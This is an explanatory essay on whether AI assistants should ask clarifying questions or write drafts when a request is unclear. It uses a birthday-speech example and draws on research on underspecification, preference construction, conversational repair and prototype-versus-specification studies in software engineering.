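# When an AI assistant should produce a draft instead of asking what the user wants

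## What can an assistant do when a request is unclear?

People type requests to AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude in ordinary language, and many of those requests leave out something the result depends on. The assistant can then ask a clarifying question about what the request means or requires, or it can produce a draft of a text, program, design or plan, which the user can accept, reject or correct. Designers and software engineers faced the same choice with their clients long before chatbots existed.

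A user might type, "Write a speech for my father, he turns 70 on Saturday." Such requests are common now. *‘I had AI write my breakup text’* (Associated Press, 2026) listed birthday tributes, love letters and wedding vows among the personal messages people have AI write.

Suppose a user asks for a speech for their father's birthday party on Saturday. The assistant could ask who will give the speech, what the father's name is, who will be in the room, how long the speech should run, whether it should be funny or moving, and whether to include any stories. That reply gives the user nothing to read out at the party. The assistant could instead write a finished 400-word speech that welcomes the guests, jokes about the number of candles, praises Dad's patience in teaching his children to ride a bicycle, and closes with a toast. The user would then have a complete speech, but the assistant would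 have made up the bicycle story.

### What the request leaves open

Some requests are unclear because they are ambiguous, meaning they have two or more distinct readings. "A speech for my father" could be a speech the user will give in his honour or one the father will give himself. Most people notice only the first reading.

The missing length is a different problem, called underspecification. The request has a single meaning but omits details that the result depends on. "A speech" can last two minutes or twenty. *Ambiguity* (2011), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a speaker with sisters in New York, Kingston and Toronto who plans to visit "one of my sisters". The listener can't tell where the speaker is going, but the phrase isn't ambiguous. Its example of someone ordering filet mignon is more useful for thinking about assistants. The customer doesn't say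 whether the meat should be cooked or raw, but the setting makes it clear, since a restaurant cooks it and a butcher sells it raw. Most requests have many harmless gaps like this. For example, an assistant doesn't need to ask whether the birthday speech should be in the language of the request.

The harmful gaps are harder to catch, and *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why. The competing readings of an ambiguous request can be found in its wording, but nothing in the wording shows that a detail is missing. Users rarely know what information the model lacks, and the model can guess the missing detail and continue. The user then sees the guess only in the final answer, if at all.

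For *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) spent two weeks logging the conversations of three junior researchers with a deep research agent, a program that searches the literature over many steps and writes a long report. They kept the conversations in which a researcher had reworded the request after getting an answer, and compared the first wording with the last. In 176 of 203 pairs, the last version contained information that the first lacked. Of those 176 first versions, 45% lacked a limit of scope such as a period or a population, 37% lacked a precise technical term, and 33% lacked a preference about the answer, such as the criteria for a comparison. The sample was only three people, and all of these conversations had already needed a second try, so 176 out of 203 is no guide to requests in general. Asking the user may not supply a missing technical term, because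 a newcomer to the field may not know it.

A user's preference about tone may also be unformed. Someone who wants a speech may not have decided whether it should be funny or tender, and may decide only on seeing an example. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an imagined user who wants a personal essay about a hard lesson. The first version is neutral and formal, which feels wrong, so the user suggests "maybe a unique tone?" The assistant asks what type of unique tone, but the user isn't sure. The next version is too emotional, and the one after that is too distant. Several turns later the user works out that the essay should be emotionally restrained but still personally revealing, which they could not have told the assistant when it asked.

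Researchers use the word "underspecification" in different ways. In *LHAW* (2026), a test that removes details from long tasks, it covers only requests that cannot succeed without the missing information, which is stricter than the encyclopedia's sense. The *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) uses "intent underspecification" for an intention that the speaker has not yet formed, and "encoding ambiguity" for a formed intention whose wording allows another reading. The difference between formed and unformed intentions matters a lot for an assistant, but it is hard to see from the request alone. According to the taxonomy, signs of an unformed intention usually appear later, when the speaker revises heavily, gives contradictory explanations, or can't clarify what the original words meant.

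### Facts the user holds and tastes the user discovers

Whether a question will help depends mostly on whether the user already knows the missing information. The user knows the father's name and the guest list, and can supply them in seconds. The assistant can't work them out, and would get the name right in a draft only by luck. But users often don't know what tone they want until they have a draft to react to.

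In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI agent. For each of ten features, such as price, neckline and material, participants could state a preference straight away, ask to see examples, or ask for a technical explanation. They went on to state a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation. This was a low bar, since any written preference counted, and the participants bought nothing. The finding that nobody stated a preference straight away for all ten features is harder to dismiss, because 28% of participants called themselves very familiar with sweaters.

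The explanations matter for speeches too. Someone who has never given a toast can't sensibly choose a word count until they learn that 800 words take about six minutes to say aloud. The sorting also differs from person to person. Gender was the only feature of the sweaters that fell into the same category for every participant. Some users will already know that their speech must be funny, so the assistant can ask them about tone as it would any other fact.

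OpenAI's *Write an anniversary message*, a page of ready-made prompts for ChatGPT, divides the work similarly. One prompt tells the assistant to ask who the message is for and which anniversary it marks, if the user hasn't said, and to invite a real memory without requiring one. It also forbids inventing memories. Another prompt tells the assistant to write a few short versions from the same facts and label each by tone (warm, romantic, lighthearted) so that the user can compare them. Following these instructions would have kept the bicycle out of the speech, but this is a product page and gives no evidence that the method works.

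A decent first rule is to ask the user for facts and use a draft to learn their tastes, but some private facts come out only because a draft gets them wrong. For example, a user may not think to mention that their parents divorced years ago, but will do so at once on reading a line about forty happy years of marriage.

### From an open question to a finished speech

An assistant can also reply in several ways that fall between the list of questions and the finished speech. The table is ordered roughly by how much the assistant asks, from most to least.

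| Reply | Example for the birthday speech | What the user does next |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | "What would you like the speech to be like?" | Composes an answer |
| Question with options | "Should it be funny, tender, or mostly stories?" | Picks one, or rejects them all |
| Partial draft or outline | "Welcome, a story from his working life, what he taught you, toast. Shall I write it out?" | Rearranges, adds, approves |
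| Several contrasting drafts | Three openings: one teasing, one sentimental, one very short | Compares and chooses |
| Draft followed by one question | A full speech, then "Is there a story only your family knows that could replace the second paragraph?" | Reads, then answers or ignores the question |
| Stated assumption with a draft | "I've assumed you are the one speaking, for about three minutes." Then the speech | Checks the assumption, reads |
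| Full draft with no comment | The speech | Reads, and finds any problem unaided |

A stated assumption is a guess about the user's intent that the assistant acts on and tells the user about, so that the user can correct it. *It Depends* (2025) has a similar category, hedging, for replies that use phrases like "if you meant X". A question with options also combines asking with drafting, since offering "funny, tender, or mostly stories" gives the user a brief idea of three possible speeches. *DimSteer* (2026), a writing tool, uses a similar idea. It shows ways a text could vary as adjustable controls, on the reasoning that a writer may realise they want something warmer or less deferential once they see the option. Contrasting drafts can also take the place of a question, because the user shows what they want by choosing one.

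Asking and drafting are the ends of a range, and a single reply can do some of both. When Su and Cardie (2026) sorted the replies of ten language models in *Knowing but Not Showing*, they had to let one reply count as both an answer and a clarifying question. In *AQuA* (2026), human annotators decided whether to answer questions about images directly, list the few things the question might refer to, or ask for clarification. They agreed almost perfectly on the clear cases and less well on whether to list or to ask.

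In practice, many replies are silent guesses, the option at the bottom of the table. The models Su and Cardie tested, all older ones such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, typically answered more than 95% of factual questions, including ambiguous ones, and seldom asked anything. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) found that the more recent GPT-5.4 also answered directly when it had no instructions about ambiguity, which made conversations shorter but led to more wrong assumptions. Silent guesses are sometimes right. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that models met unstated requirements 41.1% of the time, but prompts that left requirements out were twice as likely to give worse results after a change of model or wording.

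### Who pays for each reply

Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in communication*, list eleven costs of making oneself understood. Two fall on the speaker, who has to formulate and produce an utterance, and two on the listener, who has to receive and understand it. The other seven, including the costs of delay, mistakes and repairing mistakes, fall on both. Clark and Brennan argue that people try to keep their combined effort low, and shift these costs when the medium changes. For example, people word an email more carefully than speech because a misunderstanding by email is much harder to correct.

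A human speechwriter asks questions first because a wasted draft takes an afternoon, but a language model can write 400 words in seconds for very little money. The user's time still matters, and the replies in the table use it differently. Answering six questions about the speech takes a few minutes of thinking and typing. Reading the speech takes under two minutes, and reading three full versions takes perhaps five. *It Depends* notes that some researchers use a reply's length to approximate the mental effort it requires. This measure leaves out the effort of answering, so it underrates "What would you like the speech to be like?", which is only nine words long but may be the most tiring reply in the table.

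Some evidence suggests that composing is what people most want to avoid. In the experiment in *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026), one group had to tell a chatbot what they wanted changed in their content feed, while for the other group the system opened with an observation, such as that the feed was 75% food and fashion. The second group typed about a twelfth as many characters and reported half the effort. Half of the first group never opened the chat. However, the system could draw on each person's viewing history, which an assistant doesn't have for a new user. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), participants ranked urgency as the main reason for wanting an AI draft, but their choices followed the effort of composing, and urgency had little influence. People who come to an assistant to avoid composing have to do more of it to answer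 an open question.

The errors that are easiest to forget are the ones the user doesn't notice. A wrong name in the speech does little harm, because the user will see it. But if the speech is twice as long as the evening allows, or has a joke that will upset one of the guests, the user may approve it on Friday and discover the problem on Saturday, when it also affects the father and the guests. Wen and colleagues measured something similar in research reports. When they removed details from a request, the reports covered less of what the original request needed, but the cited documents supported the claims about as well as before. Checking the citations would therefore not have shown a reader that a report answered the wrong question.

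Each kind of reply has different drawbacks, so the best one depends on the circumstances. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the example of a driver, who can't take in a long answer covering every interpretation and may prefer a short exchange. They trained an assistant to adjust its replies to a stated penalty for each question it asks and each word of its answer.

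### How training shapes the reply

Which reply an assistant gives by default depends heavily on its training. Engineers first train a language model to predict text, repeatedly adjusting it on an enormous quantity of writing so that it gives a higher probability to the token (a word or part of one) that actually comes next. The resulting model is fluent but doesn't yet treat a request as something to respond to. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) gives an example of a model at this stage continuing an instruction as if it were any other text. Given the line about the father's speech, such a model might add a sentence about the restaurant. Engineers therefore train it further on examples of instructions with suitable replies, which is called supervised fine-tuning or instruction tuning.

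Next come judgements. People look at two or more replies to the same request and mark which they prefer, and engineers use these choices to train a second network, the reward model, to score replies. (The judge can also be another AI model.) *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B depends on the gap between their scores $r_A$ and $r_B$:

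$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the scores are equal, A wins half the time, and if A leads by one point, it wins about 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring replies more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also covers methods that skip the reward model and adjust the assistant directly on the comparisons.

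None of these steps includes a rule about when to ask. But if an annotator picks the finished birthday speech over the list of questions, training makes the assistant slightly more likely to write a finished speech the next time a request is unclear.

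## Why can people judge a draft when they cannot say what they want?

Boehm (2000) wrote in *Spiral Development* that when a developer asks users what screen layout they need for a new decision-support system, they generally reply, "I can't tell you, but I'll know it when I see it." Software engineers have an abbreviation for this answer, IKIWISI.

That reply was awkward because the client and contractor on a large project settled the requirements (what the system must do) in writing before anyone designed or programmed anything. They followed the waterfall model, the basis of most government and industry standards, in which a team finished each stage before starting the next. One of the six assumptions Boehm lists behind this method is that people can know the requirements before the system exists, which is generally false for new interactive systems. *A Spiral Model of Software Development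 and Enhancement* (Boehm, 1988) had already described the result. Teams wrote elaborate specifications for screens that nobody yet understood, then built large quantities of unusable code.

Boehm's main example comes from TRW, the contractor where the spiral model was developed. In the early 1980s a large government organisation hired TRW to build an information system for more than a thousand users. Relying largely on surveys of what users needed, TRW and the customer wrote a response time of under one second into the contract. After two thousand pages of requirements had been written, the software architects found that meeting this response time would take more than 25 powerful machines and cost nearly $100 million. TRW and the customer then built a prototype, a partial version for people to try. It showed that a response time of four seconds would satisfy users 90% of the time, and a system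 that met this target would cost $30 million.

Here the survey did get an answer, which was arguably worse than "I can't tell you" because nobody had a reason to doubt it. It is easy to ask for a one-second wait if you haven't seen the price or tried waiting four seconds. This is a single project described by an advocate of prototypes, so it can't show whether building early helps in general. Experimenters have tested that separately. Boehm also thought that some software, such as compilers and secure operating systems, is best specified in full before it is built.

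### Knowing more than one can tell

One explanation is that users know what they want but can't put it into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we can know more than we can tell. His example was a familiar face, which people can pick out among thousands without being able to say how. Similarly, a daughter may be unable to describe her father's sense of humour when asked, but can react to a draft because she knows at once that he would hate the joke about the candles.

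Research on memory offers a related explanation. Recall means producing something with few cues, as in an essay exam, and recognition means judging something in front of you, as in a multiple-choice exam. Recognition is usually easier, which is why software has menus. The comparison with drafts is loose, because people in memory experiments recognise things they have seen before, and the user has never seen the draft. But a draft still spares the user the work of composing. In *PersonaMail* (2026), a study of an email-writing tool, participants said that seeing several versions let them quickly find one they liked. One explained that revising on their own meant first working out "what my intent really is" and then finding concrete language for it.

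### Preferences that form during the choice

Both explanations assume that the user already has a preference. Many psychologists think that people often don't, and that they put one together when someone asks. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, reviews the evidence, including an experiment that Lichtenstein and Slovic ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino and published in 1973. Participants considered pairs of bets like this one, with chips worth 25 cents each:

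| Bet | Win | Lose |
|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 12 chips, with a chance of 11 in 12 | 24 chips, with a chance of 1 in 12 |
| Long shot | 79 chips, with a chance of 2 in 12 | 5 chips, with a chance of 10 in 12 |

The two bets are worth the same on average:

$$\tfrac{11}{12}\times 12-\tfrac{1}{12}\times 24 = 9 \text{ chips} \qquad \tfrac{2}{12}\times 79-\tfrac{10}{12}\times 5 = 9 \text{ chips}$$

Participants first chose which of two bets they would rather play, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the two bets about equally often, but priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Among people who had chosen the safe bet, 87% still priced the long shot higher. Slovic's explanation is that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards imprecisely, so the long shot's 79-chip prize raises its price. People choosing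 between bets focus more on the chances of winning.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott repeated the work hoping to discredit it. They had thirteen possible objections in mind, but still found preference reversals. Other economists eventually eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, but those conditions are absent when someone asks an assistant for a birthday speech.

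If the way of asking helps to create the answer, the same person may give conflicting answers to "How funny should it be, from one to ten?" and "Which of these two openings do you prefer?" Neither answer has to be the true one, but choosing between openings is at least closer to what the user will eventually do, which is read out a particular speech.

People also find some features hard to judge without a comparison. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine buying a second-hand music dictionary. Dictionary A had 10,000 entries and was like new, while dictionary B had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw only one dictionary would pay an average of $24 for A or $20 for B, according to Read the Sequences, an online collection of essays. Students who saw both would pay $19 for A and $27 for B. The gap between $24 and $20 could be chance (p = 0.1),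 but the reversal was highly significant (p < 0.001). Anyone can judge a torn cover without a comparison, but few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary.

A single draft puts the user in the position of the students who saw one dictionary. The user will notice a clumsy sentence but may not know whether 400 words is short. Hsee's result therefore supports showing two or three contrasting drafts more than showing one.

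Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) argue in *Constructing Stable Preferences* that people build preferences from scratch mostly when they are new to a kind of choice. They draw on work by Payne, Bettman and Johnson, among others. A first-time parent notices that some baby strollers are heavy but can't tell whether that is good (stable) or bad (hard to steer), while an experienced parent knows that she wants a light one.

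To study how preferences become stable, Hoeffler and Ariely showed 182 students pairs of products such as bicycles and microwaves. Half chose between the products and half only read about them. Everyone then rated the importance of each feature and marked a range around the rating to show how unsure they were. The students who had chosen gave narrower ranges, but the overall difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.055). In another experiment, people chose between annoying noises. Those who began with easy choices felt surer of their preferences than those who began with hard ones, but the total number of inconsistencies didn't differ significantly. Similarly, a user who confidently picks a good draft over a bad one may have learned very little about their own taste.

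Simonson, in *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?*, argues that much of the evidence that people construct their preferences really reflects their difficulty in judging absolute values and trade-offs. *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008) replies that stable preferences are compatible with construction, and that Simonson's notion of an "inherent" preference is unclear. Either view gives an assistant a reason to show examples. They differ more on how far to trust the user's reaction. If people construct their preferences, the first draft partly creates the taste it was meant to reveal, which is one source of the biases that drafts cause.

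### Questions nobody thought to ask

An assistant can only ask about things it has thought of. Its questions about the speech might cover the name, the audience, the length and the tone, but not whether to make jokes at the father's expense or mention his age. A finished speech will either include these things or leave them out, so the user can object to either choice.

In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues observed this in nine professionals who build products on language models. Each had up to 40 minutes with a tool for writing automatic checks on a model's output. In the standard task, the model had to list up to three well-known people or things mentioned in each of 100 tweets. Participants marked outputs good or bad, and the tool used their marks to select checks that agreed with them.

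Participants needed criteria to mark the outputs, but marking led them to change those criteria, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Hashtags caused a problem that no one had foreseen. Everyone had a rule against them, but when a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant wanted the output to leave out "Nike" entirely, while another wanted "Nike" without the symbol.

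Some of this drift may have been compromise rather than discovery. Two participants first rejected any output that listed something other than a proper noun, then decided that it was enough if most of the items were proper nouns. They may have learned that the strict rule was unnecessary, or they may have lowered their standard to what the model could do. The study's results don't show which, and an assistant can't tell either when a user accepts a third draft.

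Later work builds on the finding. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) argues that people who write scoring rules need to react to individual outputs and also compare outputs, both those with the same score and those with different scores. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) found that people's standards for AI-generated research ideas shifted between two waves of ratings, so a system tuned to the first wave was following standards that had since changed.

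Users also have to imagine what the assistant could produce. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the request "Write a toast for Taylor". A better request would say that Taylor is a best friend who is retiring, and ask for a heartwarming toast of about five minutes with some humour and a mention of golf. The user has to picture the toast before writing that request. The paper divides the difficulty into three gaps: not knowing what the model can do, how to instruct it, or what to expect from its output. Older software hid much of this problem because its designers had already decided what each button would do.

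The gulf of envisioning is a theory built from earlier research in cognitive science, but newer studies have found people who have the difficulty it describes. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), three participants struggled to turn their goals into concrete instructions. Participants in *From Prompts to Worlds* (2026), who were generating 3D scenes, often used their first prompts to test the system. One began with a general prompt just to see how it responded to simple instructions. Such users learn from a draft what the tool does with their words, whether or not they like the result. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the gulf of envisioning as a core challenge.

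### What a draft shows and leaves out

In *What Do Prototypes Prototype?* (1997), Stephanie Houde and Charles Hill separated three things a prototype can explore: the role a product would play in someone's life, how it would look and feel, and how it would work technically. They noted that even a brick can be a prototype if a designer uses it to represent the weight and size of a future device. Anyone who picks it up can tell whether it's too heavy, but not whether the buttons are in the right place.

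*The Anatomy of Prototypes* (Lim, Stolterman and Tenenberg, 2008) describes a prototype as a filter. The designer leaves out most of the product so that people attend to the part in question. The best prototype is the simplest one that makes that part visible, so a finished speech is often a poor prototype. If the assistant is unsure about the speech's structure, it could show the user an outline instead of 400 words of prose. If it is unsure about tone, one finished paragraph would be enough. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026) proposes almost the same approach for long AI tasks. For a literature review, the assistant might list themes so that the user can check the scope, or write one full paragraph to show the intended depth and tone.

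People notice some qualities of a draft only when they use it. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), eight people rated AI answers over two weeks and rated them again an average of about 44 hours later. Some changed their ratings after running the code or trying the advice. TRW's users likewise had something they could operate. Similarly, someone who reads a draft speech aloud will notice a sentence that is too long to say in one breath.

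### Is a draft like saying "You mean…?"

In conversation, speaker and listener work together until both believe the listener has understood well enough for their current purpose. Clark and Brennan call this grounding. A listener who hasn't understood can prompt the speaker to fix the problem, which linguists call repair.

*Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) examined how people resolve problems of hearing or understanding in informal conversations in 12 languages, including English, Mandarin and Argentine Sign Language. It found 2,053 cases in 48.5 hours of conversation, about one every 1.4 minutes. Listeners in every language used the same three main methods. They asked an open question ("Huh?"), asked about one part ("Who?"), or offered a guess for the speaker to confirm ("She had a boy?").

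When a remark is unclear, "Huh?" takes the listener the least effort, at an average of 3.7 characters against 13.0 for a specific guess. Yet people tended to choose the most specific method they could. They used open questions like "Huh?" more when something had stopped them from hearing, and the estimated chance of one rose from 39% to 78% with noise. A specific guess takes the listener more effort but saves the speaker some, since "yeah" is usually a sufficient reply. The question and reply together were on average only about as long as the unclear remark.

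A draft resembles such a guess in that the assistant does the extra work and the user gets something specific to accept or correct. But "She had a boy?" contains one guess, while a 400-word speech contains dozens. If the user says "yeah, great", it is unclear whether they have approved the bicycle story. The listener's guess also concerns something the speaker already meant, while a draft often decides things the user hasn't thought about. A stated assumption such as "I've assumed you are the one speaking" is therefore much closer to what people do in conversation. The research also gives little support for writing a draft with no idea what the user wants, because listeners are only as specific as their understanding allows.

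A written question, unlike a quick "Who?" across the table, may never get a reply. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* found that Reddit users often started repairs that nobody completed. An assistant that writes a draft instead of asking a clarifying question at least leaves the user with the draft if they abandon the conversation.

### What people can say when asked

None of these explanations applies to an allergy, which people can state without seeing a draft. Suppose a user with a nut allergy asks for a week of dinners, and the first draft happens to contain no nuts. The user likes it and has no reason to mention the allergy, and the following week's plan includes an almond tart. A draft reveals a constraint only by breaking it, while the user could answer "Does anyone have a food allergy?" in a few seconds. People can usually state their budgets and deadlines too, although these can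 turn out to be more flexible than they first say, as the one-second response time was.

Drafts are also bad at revealing what is missing. Suppose the family always tells the story of how the father once drove all night to bring his daughter home from university. No draft will contain that story, and a pleasant, generic speech gives the user nothing to object to. The assistant might learn it by asking for a story that only the family knows, though it can still miss it if it asks only about length and tone.

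People cannot always judge a draft, either. Participants in the spreadsheet study were often unsure what to question in the result or how it could be better. Someone who has never heard a good toast may say "I'll know it when I see it" and be wrong.

Questions can even help people get started, which is supposed to be the main advantage of a draft. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), summarising earlier research on prompting, reports that people who don't know how to start benefit from ready-made design questions. In Shankar and colleagues' study, eight of the nine participants were pleasantly surprised by how well the tool's suggested criteria matched what they wanted. Most saw these suggestions before marking any outputs, so they could recognise a good criterion in a list without a draft.

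*How Systems Treat Intent* (2026), a review of tools for creating things with AI, found that designers often rely on users to recognize what they want among generated candidates, even when users already have a clear intention. It attributes this partly to how easily these systems can generate candidates. For example, a user who already knows that a speech must last three minutes has to read a six-minute draft before saying so.

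*MAIA* (2026) tested questions on commissioning a piece of art, a task where drafts ought to do well. One system asked the client bounded either/or questions, and another generated a brief without asking any. Participants said the questions made the brief "much more complete and thorough", and one felt the system was teaching them how to write a commission. They complained that the other system produced random material. But they also objected that the questions came without pictures. One asked, "only text?", and another thought it would help to see the final image. Some wanted to skip the questions and type the details directly.

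## Do software projects go better when something is built before the requirements are settled?

In 1982, seven teams of students at the University of California, Los Angeles, spent ten weeks writing the same program. Four teams had to settle the requirements on paper first, and three had to build a prototype first. *Prototyping Versus Specifying* (Boehm, Gray and Seewaldt, 1984) reported that the prototyping teams' products performed roughly as well as the others, with about 40% less code and 45% less work.

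The program estimated the cost of a software project. A user described each component by its size and 16 ratings, such as staff experience, and the program applied a published model called COCOMO. Since the model supplied the calculations, most of the design work went into the menus, forms and reports, and the user interface made up at least two thirds of the finished code.

Kwan and Berry's *Specify First or Build First?* describes a course in which a specifying team handed in its requirements in week 3 and its design in week 6. A prototyping team wrote neither document but demonstrated a prototype in week 5. The course leaders commented on all of this work and rated the products at the end.

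*Prototyping and Specifying* (Mathiassen, Seewaldt and Stage, 1995) gives the averages for both groups and for two later teams that mixed the methods. The ratings run from 0 to 10.

| | Specifying (4 teams, 1982) | Prototyping (3 teams, 1982) | Mixed (2 teams, 1990) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3,391 | 2,064 | 4,786 |
| Hours of work per team | 584 | 325 | 743 |
| Lines per hour | 5.8 | 6.3 | 6.4 |
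| Functionality | 6.08 | 4.78 | 7.17 |
| Robustness | 5.13 | 3.89 | 7.84 |
| Ease of use | 3.25 | 4.67 | 7.00 |
| Ease of learning | 3.71 | 4.89 | 6.00 |

The ratings for the 1982 groups add up to almost the same total (18.17 for specifying and 18.23 for prototyping). The specified programs did more and were better protected against crashes and lost data, while the prototyped programs were easier to use and learn. Boehm and colleagues also found that the specifying teams produced more coherent designs, with parts that were easier to fit together.

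Both groups wrote about six lines an hour, so the prototyping teams saved time by writing less. Some of what they left out was probably padding, but some was probably useful, since they were rated lower for functionality. Kwan and Berry report that specifying teams welcomed a proposed feature as "just another sentence in the spec", while prototyping teams said they would add it if they had time. An assistant's questions may inflate a request in the same way. A user who is asked whether the birthday speech should mention the father's career, his garden and all five grandchildren can say yes to everything without picturing how long the speech will become.

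### What seven teams can show

Seven teams is a very small sample. There are 35 ways to pick three teams out of seven:

$$\binom{7}{3} = 35$$

Even if all three prototyping teams had worked fewer hours than all four specifying teams, chance alone would produce that ranking one time in 35. If one specifying team had beaten the slowest prototyping team, the chance of a result at least that favourable to prototyping would be 2 in 35, which misses the usual 5% standard. Kwan and Berry call the difference in hours significant, but they also mention a 1965 experiment in which one programmer was 28 times as effective as another with the same experience. One such programmer could decide a contest between seven teams.

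The groups weren't well matched either. Members of the prototyping teams had an average of 53 months of programming experience, including 18 in Pascal, the language they used. Members of the specifying teams had 36 months, including 7 in Pascal. The prototyping teams were also smaller, with seven people in three teams, compared with eleven in four. Per person, they worked about 139 hours and the specifying teams about 212, a difference of 34% instead of 45%. The specifying teams spent some of their extra hours on two documents that only they had to write. The people who rated the products had already reviewed each team's work, so they knew which method it had used.

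A bigger problem with applying this experiment to assistants is that it compared ways of designing an interface for a known calculation, so the students didn't have to find out what an uncertain client wanted. It does show that building early can save a lot of work on a small interactive program, and that the resulting product may be worse in ways that a pleasant interface hides.

### Mixing the two methods

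In 1990, Mathiassen and colleagues had five students at Aalborg University build the same program in two teams, one of three and one of two. The teams followed Boehm's spiral model. In each cycle of the model, a team works out what is most likely to go wrong, then writes a specification or builds a prototype to deal with that risk.

The two mixed teams scored higher than both earlier groups on every rating, but they had better computers and fewer other courses, and they helped to design and evaluate the experiment. Two of the three raters were their supervisors. Mathiassen and colleagues therefore compare only the pattern of the scores. The mixed teams did best on robustness, which was the prototyping teams' weakest point, but they also worked the longest hours.

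The students' diaries show that they decided what to do next by judging risks from intuition and experience, without calculating anything. They discovered new risks while dealing with the old ones. They also wrote code just to learn from it, intending to throw it away.

Mathiassen and colleagues explain the value of combining analysis with experiments through what they call the Principle of Limited Reduction. Analysis makes a complicated situation manageable by simplifying it, but the simplification may be wrong, so it needs testing. Experiments reduce uncertainty by producing new information, which then needs organising. For an assistant, this means that a user's answers to questions still need testing in a draft, and that after several rounds of comments on drafts, it may be worth writing down what the user has decided.

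In later experiments, student teams that built prototypes in a spiral process also needed less effort, and their products had fewer reported defects and pleased customers more. Success or failure depended heavily on how well a team managed the process.

### Evidence from commercial projects

Student programs are much smaller than commercial ones. *Trade-offs between Productivity and Quality in Selecting Software Development Practices* (MacCormack, Kemerer and colleagues, 2003) surveyed the managers of 29 projects at Hewlett-Packard. The median project had nine people and took 14 months to produce 70,000 new lines of code. Managers reported that the first prototype customers saw contained between 0% and 90% of the product's final functionality, with a median of 40%.

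Projects that showed customers a less complete prototype had fewer defects and higher productivity. In MacCormack and colleagues' statistical model of a typical project, showing a prototype at 20% of functionality instead of 40% was associated with a fall in customer-reported defects from 35.6 to 26.0 a month per million lines of code. Output rose from 18.1 to 26.5 lines per person per day, which they report as a 35% increase, though their figures give 46%. Early prototyping was the only one of the eight practices surveyed that was associated with both improvements in the models.

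The survey also offered some support for specifying requirements first, since teams whose requirements were more complete when they started programming wrote more code per day. But this link disappeared once the researchers controlled for early prototypes and daily builds, in which a team assembles the whole program every day. MacCormack and colleagues suggest that customers' reactions to a prototype can substitute for the information in a full specification.

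A correlation can't establish that building early makes projects go better, because a capable team with a cooperative customer may well both show its work early and make fewer mistakes. MacCormack and colleagues started with a dozen possible predictors for 29 projects, removed outliers, and dropped predictors one at a time until only significant ones were left, a procedure that tends to exaggerate effects. Lines of code per day is also an odd measure of success, since the prototyping teams of 1982 did well partly by writing fewer lines. The finding that early and partial prototypes go with fewer defects is more relevant to assistants than the productivity finding, because it favours showing an outline or one section before a complete draft.

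Kwan and Berry looked for other studies comparing specification with building and found too few to support a general conclusion. They explain that an experiment cheap enough to repeat has to use a toy problem, and no company will pay to build a real system twice. That leaves case histories, which are hard to interpret. Among 25 NASA projects, for example, those that spent about 4% of their development cost on preliminary study went over budget by as much as 165%, while those that spent 23% went over by as little as 20%. The extra study may have prevented mistakes or just produced a more realistic budget.

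Another of their cases is a drawing program that Lihua Ou wrote with Berry as the customer. Ou planned to spend two months on the requirements, but Berry insisted on more, and that stage took nearly five months and eleven versions of the user's manual. Design, programming and testing then took about four months instead of the seven Ou had planned, so the project finished on time. But earlier students had already built prototypes of the program, and Berry knew what he wanted because he had used them, so the case isn't clear evidence for specifying first.

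### The evidence for asking

Researchers have run more experiments on ways of questioning people. Davis, Dieste and colleagues reviewed these studies in *Effectiveness of Requirements Elicitation Techniques* (2006) and concluded that interviews, preferably structured ones, were among the most effective methods. Card sorting (arranging cards into groups), ranking, and thinking aloud during a task tended to do worse. The analyst's experience made no apparent difference, and the studies found no significant benefit from intermediate representations, usually diagrams and other notations made along the way.

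There is also little evidence behind these conclusions. *Systematic review and aggregation of empirical studies on elicitation techniques* (Dieste and Juristo, 2011) started with 564 publications, of which 26 were usable. Those contained 30 studies, which tested 43 techniques on 50 measures, so few of their results could be checked against one another. The review extracted 17 findings about interviews, card sorting, thinking aloud and laddering, a method in which the analyst builds a hierarchy from the person's answers.

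*Updating a Systematic Review about Selection of Software Requirements Elicitation Techniques* (Dieste, Lopez and Ramos) added 13 more studies and reached the same conclusion. Interviews produced more information, and more complete information, than several other methods. They were easier to carry out than laddering or rating scales, and took about as long as the other methods.

These findings compare different ways of asking, and none compares an interview with a prototype. Dieste and colleagues also note that nearly all the studies used participants with a lot of experience of the subject. In the one study they singled out for its inexperienced participants, the techniques tended to perform the same. Interviews may therefore have done well because the participants already knew the answers.

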